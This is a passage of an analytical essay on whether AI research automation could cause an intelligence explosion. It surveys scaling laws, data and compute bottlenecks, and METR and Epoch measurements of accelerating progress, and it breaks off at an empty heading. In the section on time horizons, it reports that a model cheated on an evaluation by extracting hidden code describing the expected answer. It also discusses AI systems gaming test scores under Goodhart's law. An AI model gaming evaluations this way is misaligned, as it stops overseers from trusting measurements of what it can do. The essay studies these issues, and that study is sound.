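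In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) say that none of these theories could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on real text. They offer what they call the first theory that can, when training is limited by data. It uses two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable numbers, and it closely matched the results of training two kinds of network on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

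This is stronger evidence than another fitted curve, because the theory could easily have failed. If it is right, the exponent depends mainly on the language, at least for networks of this kind, and better methods would mostly improve efficiency by a constant factor. But the theory was tested on only two collections of text, and a very different way of learning might not follow the formula. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also traces scaling to the statistics of language, starting from the rule that a few words are very common and most are rare. It derives limits on the rate of improvement but doesn't predict the observed exponents.

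### What does a lower loss buy?

A complete theory of loss would still not explain which skills a model gains as its loss falls. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) says it is "not yet fully understood" why training on next-token prediction produces such broad abilities. One explanation is that the training text comes from many different tasks. To predict well, a model has to work out from the start of a text which task it is facing and then adapt, which is in-context learning. Ideal training on every computable task, with simpler tasks given more weight, would produce Solomonoff's predictor.

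Real models only approximate the ideal, and Li and Teng proved that a model with a tiny average shortfall can still make enormous errors on rare tasks. For example, a model might predict perfectly except after one rare opening, where it guesses at random. Training hardly penalises this because the opening almost never comes up, but the model fails repeatedly in a task that always begins that way. If that task makes up a millionth of the training mix, the model's total error on it can be about a million times the average shortfall, so a shortfall of 0.01 could become an error of around 10,000. Averaged over the whole mix, the extra error is still about as small as the shortfall.

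A model can therefore do very well on a broad set of tests and badly on an unusual task. This is worrying for research because new problems are almost by definition unusual. But the theorem describes the worst case, and real models may do much better. One possible remedy is to make the task more common in training. If it were a thousand times as common and the average shortfall stayed the same, the worst-case error would fall about a thousandfold.

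Skill can also rise much more suddenly than loss falls. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that makes mistakes on 10% of steps almost never succeeds. At 1% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, 90% of the time. Each improvement cuts errors tenfold, but the effect on success depends on how long the task is and whether the model can repair its mistakes. Nobody knows either of these for a discovery that hasn't been made yet.

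### What would a cleverer researcher add?

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives this game as an example of ability that large numbers couldn't replace. One chess game proves little about science, but it illustrates the kind of ability that the growth models leave out. Ord says that the lack of a model of an explosion of intelligence, rather than of labour, remains an important gap.

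Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to define that gap in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), whose central question is how much new ability a mind gets by reinvesting the ability it already has. He illustrates it with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because some neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands thinking that well.

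He sets out three possibilities, each with an argument in its favour.

| Return on reinvested ability | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Well below one | Most search problems need exponentially more work for each further gain | Progress fizzles out |
| Slightly above one | The world economy reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually |
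| Well above one | Evolution improved human brains without needing ever longer periods, and people have never been able to redesign their own | Ability explodes |

In the first case, an AI that put in a million units of work might gain only the logarithm of a million, about 13.8 units. Reinvesting those would raise its gain by roughly 0.00001 units.

The historical evidence is mixed. In chess, multiplying computing power by a given factor adds only a fixed number of points to a program's rating. But better methods can also raise the rating. Deep Rybka 3 ran at about a fifth of the speed of Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov in 1997, yet it was rated about 500 points higher because its methods were better. Yudkowsky concludes that no single law covers all the historical cases, and that researchers should model the causes behind each one.

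Even so, he expected an explosion, because he thought history ruled out most of the regular curves that wouldn't lead to one. His argument from evolution is the weakest part, because human achievements also owe a great deal to language and accumulated knowledge, so it's hard to tell how much came from better brains. Evolution may also have faced different difficulties than an engineer would. He proposed writing every position as explicit curves, comparing them in one framework and then testing them against history. Thirteen years later, Ord still finds no agreed measure of intelligence to plot on such a curve.

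### Can intelligence explode?

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. Ord explains that intelligence is then capability per unit of input, where the inputs include training data, built-in knowledge and computing power. By this definition, a more sample-efficient learning method would make a machine more intelligent if its other inputs stayed the same. But it doesn't follow from this definition that discovery would speed up, because a slow learner that has already read everything might still discover more than a fast learner that knows very little.

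In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the physicist and computer scientist Marcus Hutter prefers to define intelligence by what an agent can do. He measures it as the ability to achieve goals in many environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the highest possible score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that combines Solomonoff's predictor with a method for choosing actions. No real computer could run AIXI. Intelligence on this scale has an upper limit, just as tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that no player can improve on.

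Whether progress towards a ceiling looks like an explosion depends on the scale, and the choice of scale is partly arbitrary. A chess program whose score I rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 barely improves on that scale, but measured as 1 / (1 − I), it goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the first scale more plausible but notes that a tiny advantage can decide a competition. He doubts that people are close to the ceiling but can't rule it out, and he leaves open whether what follows would count as an explosion.

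*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) also points out that exponential growth in intelligence becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chess ratings use such a scale. A program that steadily gains 400 points every five years increases its odds of beating a fixed opponent tenfold each time. Ord shows that if a measure grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the scale. Doubling is easier to define for efficiency, because twice the efficiency means doing the same work with half the computing.

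Hutter also separated intelligence from speed. If a mind and everything around it ran twice as fast, nothing would change from its point of view. If only the mind ran faster, it could think longer about each observation, but it would have to wait longer for the next one. He suspected that thinking can extract only so much from limited information. Sample efficiency might matter most here, because a learner that gets more from each observation would run short of useful information later. Hutter also thought that an explosion on fixed computing power "seems implausible", even with better algorithms, but he gave no calculation. Eth and Davidson's higher estimate comes from a model that leaves intelligence out.

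### What can we conclude without a theory?

The case for extending trends doesn't need a theory of intelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, because models become ten times as efficient to run and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If these trends lasted until AI contributed as much as all human researchers, the combined effort would be about 13 times as large a year later. With λ at 0.6 in Jones's equation, that would make progress about 4.7 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. This result doesn't require a feedback loop, although the paper also gives roughly even odds that AI progress would start to accelerate by itself.

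However, the argument assumes that cheaper copies can replace researchers, which is one of the links that lack a theory. Yudkowsky raised another problem when he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power kept to the same trend after machines had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Human engineers had produced the trend, so why would it stay the same when much faster minds did the engineering? This is a good reason to distrust the trend after AI takes over research, though it doesn't establish whether progress would then be faster or slower.

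Jones's equation has a similar weakness. With λ at 0.6, it implies that a million times as many researchers would work about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year's progress in a little over two hours, even though a single training run takes months. Economists developed the equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody has tested it on an increase this large.

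It is therefore reasonable to suspend judgement about whether faster learning would set off an explosion, but that doesn't mean assuming that nothing unusual will happen. Yudkowsky argues that people who don't know should spread their probabilities widely and prepare for several outcomes. Past trends are probably a fair guide while people still direct most research, but after that the range of plausible speeds of progress should be much wider.

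### Measuring the missing quantities

Experiments could supply some of the missing numbers. For example, to measure how much software progress comes from better data, researchers could train four models, one for each combination of an old or new training method with an old or new collection of text. If most of the gain came from the text, it would be a mistake to count it as progress in learning methods.

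Another proposal is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve their models. If teams with a quarter of the chips found nearly as many improvements, a fixed stock of hardware would be a smaller obstacle to an intelligence explosion than many people expect. Researchers could also check how often the methods that work best in small models also work best in large ones. The final test would need a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations could afford.

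None of these experiments varies the speed of learning. To do that, a company could build two groups of AI researchers with the same knowledge and computing power, give one group a more sample-efficient learning method, and compare what they discover. The company could use shadow evaluations on unpublished research questions as the test, but it would need many more than two questions to tell the groups apart.

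## Would data, experiments or computing power hold it back?

Fast-learning AI researchers would still need data to learn from, chips to test their ideas on and, in many fields, time to wait for results. Some of these needs could slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Others would limit only what the improved AI could do outside that loop.

### Skills that nobody has recorded

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automated AI research would not quickly produce an AI that is good at everything. Machines, like people, get good at what they practise, and for most kinds of work AI companies have nothing for them to practise on. Programming is the main exception, because the code online is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. Reed compares learning a job from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary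 instead of games.

If he is right, better sample efficiency won't solve the problem, because even a learner that needs a thousandth as much data can't learn when there is none.

Reed doubts that simulated practice could fill the gap, because automated researchers couldn't tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was any good. They might raise the AI's test scores without improving its skill. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. He sees signs of this in programming, where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. Some of the data also doesn't exist yet, since nobody knows which products customers will choose until a company offers them.

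Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new fields. It cites AlphaZero, the Transformer and the human brain, whose way of learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory. AI researchers could therefore develop a sample-efficient method inside a data centre and collect data on each job afterwards. They could check that the method was general by developing it on maths and programming, then trying it on accounting software, government IT systems and the online game World of Warcraft.

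Such a check would partly answer another of Reed's objections, that nobody can judge a method for continual learning without a varied set of real problems. But the examples are weaker than they look. Chess and Go have complete rules and a clear winner. The Transformer works for images and sound, but developers had to supply huge numbers of pictures and recordings. The brain is the best example, because people learn new jobs from little data. However, it evolved in the physical and social world and only later proved useful for abstract work, whereas a method developed in a data centre would start with abstract work and then have to prove useful in the physical and social world.

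### Three hundred years of experience

Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could collect the data by recording their screens and wearing head-mounted cameras. Within four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job, counted in ordinary working days (1,000 people times four months is 333 years).

Whether that is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. If a person needs a year to learn the job, an AI that needs 300 times as much experience would have barely enough. One that needs 1,000 times as much would have to wait a year for the recordings. If the gap were as large as Llama 3's, 75,000-fold, the thousand workers would have to wear their cameras for 75 years. The plan works only if the AI has already become far more sample-efficient, as Forethought assumes.

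Four months of a thousand people's work also differs from one very long career. Something that happens to a worker once in 30 years would appear about 11 times, which is more than most people see in a lifetime. But no recording would be long enough to show both a decision to hire someone and how that person was doing two years later. The recordings would also show only what the experts did, not what would have happened if the AI had tried something else.

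Present methods can't make much use of raw recordings anyway. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the recordings are probably too unstructured, and that rushing the work would "just produce slop". In the same article, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. He expects that the first attempt to learn from these recordings would fail, and that many such delays would add several years to an AI takeoff.

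Companies may also refuse to share their data, even when a deal would benefit everyone. In an example from Forethought, Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each earn $1 a year from sandwiches. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third company gets $4 of that because it controls the one thing still missing. An equal split of the $9 would give each company only $3, so each would rather be the only holdout. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is. It expects many firms to share their data privately if the AI trained on it works only for them, and it expects competition to push the rest into adopting AI. It guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

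So far, the dispute is mostly about how widely an explosion would spread. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the narrow skills that improve AI algorithms from the broad skills that the rest of the economy needs. In its model, progress in narrow skills can accelerate while progress in broad ones doesn't. Reed's argument is compatible with an explosion limited to narrow skills.

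But Reed also told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills that take experience to learn, such as designing experiments, running huge computer clusters and judging which ideas are promising. Forethought replies that AI companies do this work themselves, so they can see where their models fail and write new tests and examples. That reply is convincing for tasks that take a day or a week, but less so for choosing a research direction that takes a year to show results, because even a large company makes few such choices.

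### Better than the best human example

Developers have improved their training data largely by drawing on what people already know. They remove bad text, pay experts for demonstrations and turn existing software into practice tasks. OpenAI, for instance, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI is better than the best experts, this source runs out, because experts can't demonstrate skills they don't have.

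The AI would then have to make better examples itself. It could spend hours on a problem that it can't solve quickly, keep the good solution and train the next model to reach it in minutes. The new model could then spend hours on harder problems. Forethought thinks this would work because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. This is already possible in mathematics, where OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations could now serve as an example that no person had been able to provide. It is harder to see how a model working on a company's strategy would check whether another hour of thought had improved its answer.

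Forethought expects the loss of human examples to delay an explosion but not stop it because, as with the paradigm tax, every step would take longer by about the same factor. It adds that the data in many fields is already close to the best that experts can produce. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

Forethought's argument assumes that data keeps improving and only costs more. If data largely stopped improving, progress would suffer more. Suppose that half of the past doublings in AI efficiency came from better human data, and that researchers had estimated returns of 1.2 from the whole record. Without the gains from data, returns would be 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. The argument is therefore strongest where a machine can check its own answers, which includes a good part of AI research but not all of it.

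### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers learn a lot by trying things. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how the developers of Tülu 3, a language model, added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions and found that the model also got better at maths and reasoning. Interconnects calls this a lucky find. Researchers might not have predicted it by thinking longer, and every such trial uses computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results.

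How serious this is depends on how well research labour can substitute for computing power. Economists often describe the combination with a formula. If K is the computing power available for research, L is the amount of research labour and both matter equally at the start, then

research effort = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here σ measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. The table shows the pace research could reach, as a multiple of its starting pace, if labour grew and computing power stayed the same. It assumes that the pace is proportional to research effort and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

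| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution is below one, progress has a maximum pace, however many researchers there are and however fast they think. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new ideas got *easier* to find, and in that case human researchers could produce an explosion without AI.

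Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. It is higher when the company can more easily replace people with chips. Their estimate was 2.58, which would easily allow an explosion.

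A second version of the model uses the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, rather than the raw amount of computing. It gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The estimates diverge because computing got much cheaper while the leading models got much bigger. As the price of computing fell, companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks as if computing could easily replace people. But the price of a single near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, and wages' share of spending still fell. We would expect this if companies needed the experiments and couldn't replace them with more people.

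Neither number is very reliable. The study had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their data. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second calculation, as an explanation and, divided by three, as part of what is being explained. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

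The higher estimate also depends heavily on the method. When Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as similar, although the fall took the estimate below one. This may matter less in practice than it seems, since the formula would still allow research to go more than 300 times as fast. In their later paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive. The paper suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. The answers would only be opinions, but the survey would cost very little.

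Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several reasons for expecting a fairly high limit on how much research could speed up. Estimates from other industries imply a maximum of 2- to 100-fold, but those estimates come from small changes in the number of workers and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. Clever researchers can also design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones.

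Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. If efficiency doubles, they can run twice as many on models of a given ability. Both labour and experiments then grow, and the limits in the table no longer apply. A sceptic can answer that experiments have to grow with the leading models. If a company uses its better algorithms to train a more capable model on the same chips, a test at a hundredth of full size still takes a hundredth of the computing.

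Forethought replies that if this argument were right, progress should already have slowed. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so researchers can run fewer experiments near full size, yet progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence that they can learn from smaller tests, although the number of researchers also grew greatly over that period, which may have hidden some of the effect of having fewer large experiments. Whitfill and Wu add that being able to rely on small tests isn't enough. If a test at a thousandth of full size works as well as a full one, researchers can run a thousand times as many, but that gain comes only once. For the limit to keep rising, they would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

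Even without a maximum pace, scarce chips could prevent an explosion by lowering the returns to research. If σ is exactly one and computing has a weight of two thirds in research effort, a thousandfold increase in labour alone raises that effort only tenfold. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses that weight, which cuts the returns to about a third of their previous value and puts them below one. Some methods also help only in larger training runs. Forethought concedes that if progress would be half as fast without growth in training compute, the returns would halve, and that this could very plausibly block an explosion.

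In its 2025 note, Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. It expected shortages of computing power to matter little at first and much more after several tenfold increases in research labour. That expectation seems reasonable if small experiments remain informative. If they don't, the slowdown could begin almost at once. We can't tell from the present data which is more likely.

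### Is intelligence limited by its surroundings?

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* makes a broader objection, that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone would help little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. In his example, a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few words and no books, and could not have done much with their talent. He also argued that today's most gifted people don't achieve results in proportion to their gifts.

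Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that chimpanzees live on the same planet as people but haven't built rockets, so a better brain can clearly make a large difference. We can learn little about what is possible from differences between people, because all human brains have nearly the same design. And every learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot.

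His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days without studying any human games and surpassed all human players. It shows that a machine can sometimes exceed what a culture has achieved without learning from that culture. But Go is an unusually favourable case, because the program could play as many games as it liked and always knew who had won. Interconnects makes a similar point about AlphaGo, that for such systems the game was the entire world. A company trying to learn what its customers want has no such simulator.

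Chollet's point about culture is also weaker for AI than for people. A newborn has to learn everything again, while a developer can copy a model already trained on much of what people have written. Chollet might reply that much of culture consists of habits and institutions that nobody has written down, which would again raise Reed's problem of missing data.

Chollet also claimed that systems that improve themselves tend to progress in a straight line or level off, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, as people found ways around one shortage after another. That growth refutes the claim about straight lines, but steady exponential growth isn't an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky himself expected bottlenecks to limit progress somewhat. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times as fast but could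 do no new experiments in physics or biology, progress might be only about 50 times as fast.

### Waiting for the world

Faster thinking won't answer some questions any sooner. Transformer reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei agrees that experiments that must be done in sequence would cause delays. It suggests that an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. An early sign of slower ageing would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that the sign predicted longer lives. Records of people doctors have already followed for decades might help with that.

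AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades to develop, partly because each new version has to be safe before it can gather experience on the road. Those cars relied on methods that need far more practice than a teenager does, so a future AI that could learn from fewer miles might face a shorter delay. But people would probably still want to see it drive safely for a long time before trusting it.

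Faster learning is most useful when each trial is slow. Suppose engineers need 20 rounds of tests to develop a new battery. Each round lasts three months and depends on the one before, so the work takes five years. If they learned four times as much from each round, they might need only five rounds, or 15 months. Thinking a thousand times as fast between rounds would save much less time, because they spend most of the five years waiting for results. However much they learned from each round, they would still need at least one, which takes three months.

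Interconnects points out that a robot's AI may also need constant retraining just to stay as good as it was, because robots wear out and their surroundings change. Forethought's thousand workers could supply recordings, but the robots would still need time to practise with their own bodies.

Physical trials would hold back medicine and manufacturing much more than AI software, where most experiments run on computers. An intelligence explosion in software could therefore be over before the first drugs it produced had finished trials. But if AI also needed better chips to keep improving, it would have to wait for factories to be built, and a breakthrough in learning would do little to speed up construction.

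## Are AI capabilities already rising faster?

If AI is already helping to build better AI, its capabilities should be rising faster now than they were a year or two ago. The two main measures of this come from METR, which tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI and combines the results of many tests into one score. Neither measure shows what causes a speed-up, so METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026, studying the company's own data.

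### How long a task can a model complete?

Tadepalli's growth model used METR's time horizon, the human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR hires software engineers and other specialists to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

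chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k).

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is five hours and k is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance is an average over tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

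*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR repeated the measurements with a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although the true figure for Opus could be anywhere from three to twelve hours. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

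That looks like acceleration, but some of it depends on the choice of tasks. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks, and it fell by a fifth when METR changed the tasks and re-measured the models. The human times are also least certain for the long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take people at least eight hours, METR had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

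In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in the human completion times matter. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individuals normally differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 16-hour horizon could really be 7 hours or 37. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would affect the trend.

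By May 2026, the newest models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month, with a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Extending the three trends one year from Opus 4.5 gives horizons of about 19, 37 and 93 hours. These are very different speeds of progress, but all three horizons exceed 16 hours, so measurements on these tasks can't reliably show whether progress is accelerating.

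Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating.

### One score from many tests

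The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, avoids relying on a single set of tasks. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))),

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from published results. It can therefore compare two models that have no test in common, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

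Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 scores 50%, and models at 160, 170 and 180 score 73%, 88% and 95%. Each ten-point gain adds less to the score than the one before because the test is getting too easy, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

Since the middle of 2024, around when developers introduced reasoning models, the best score to date has risen by about 14 points a year, about twice as fast as before. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best model, GPT-6 Astra. A gain of that size would usually take over four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within days.

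Epoch AI also tested directly for acceleration and found it on three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and maths, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have trained their models hardest. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

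A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows whether each point on the index represents the same gain in capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this with temperature, where one degree is the same step anywhere on the scale. No measure of AI capability has this property. The ECI can rise in a straight line while another reasonable measure of the same models curves upwards, as with the chess ratings in the earlier discussion of intelligence.

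### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took up the time of about two and a half people. The staff held around 15 interviews and saw test results for unreleased models and data on computing, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

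In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate is for tasks with a clear standard of success. Team members disagreed, and the team wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called the AECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

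METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It considers this attribution very uncertain, but is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. If the pace has doubled, an 80% share means that AI help alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast, and a 50% share means 1.5 times. The estimate doesn't show whether AI helped Anthropic find better learning methods or mainly helped with other work.

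AI has mostly sped up research by assisting people. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI's researchers likewise credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), although one pretraining specialist said that an agent had suggested important ones.

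METR saw no shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more information.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, especially since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

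One point in favour of the judgement is that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who is optimistic about models learning on the job, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Does the speed-up depend on how one draws the line?

Several reasonable analyses of the index give smaller numbers than 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Among public models alone, progress might have jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a smaller acceleration also fitted quite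 well.

| Models and method | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's models without the newest unreleased ones | 1.7 |
| A jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper line | 1.63 |
| Other developers' models included in the analysis | 1.4 |
| METR's full range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do.

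An unusually slow baseline would have the same effect. On METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so if that is a 1.9-fold acceleration, the earlier trend must have been about 15 points a year. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, and it had fallen behind for reasons unrelated to AI help, the acceleration would be 1.45-fold instead.

The blogger nostalgebraist gives a reason to suspect this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The ECI's overall growth rate doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI, which had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's models showed an acceleration of about the same size only in late 2025. No one attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

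This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, and OpenAI's recent record also gives it some support. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's version. That is only 17% faster, although OpenAI's researchers also use AI agents heavily. If AI help had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, we would expect a larger effect at OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because the companies use different versions of the index and their agents may not be equally useful. METR has also seen internal evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist hasn't.

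METR also lists reasons its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and automating more research could raise them again. The index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Even a true doubling could be a one-off speed-up. METR's main estimate compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and a steeper one after it. In an intelligence explosion, the second line would curve upwards, but about a year of noisy scores is too little data to tell whether it does. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant. If AI help is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models get better at research, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly.

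### Progress on messier work

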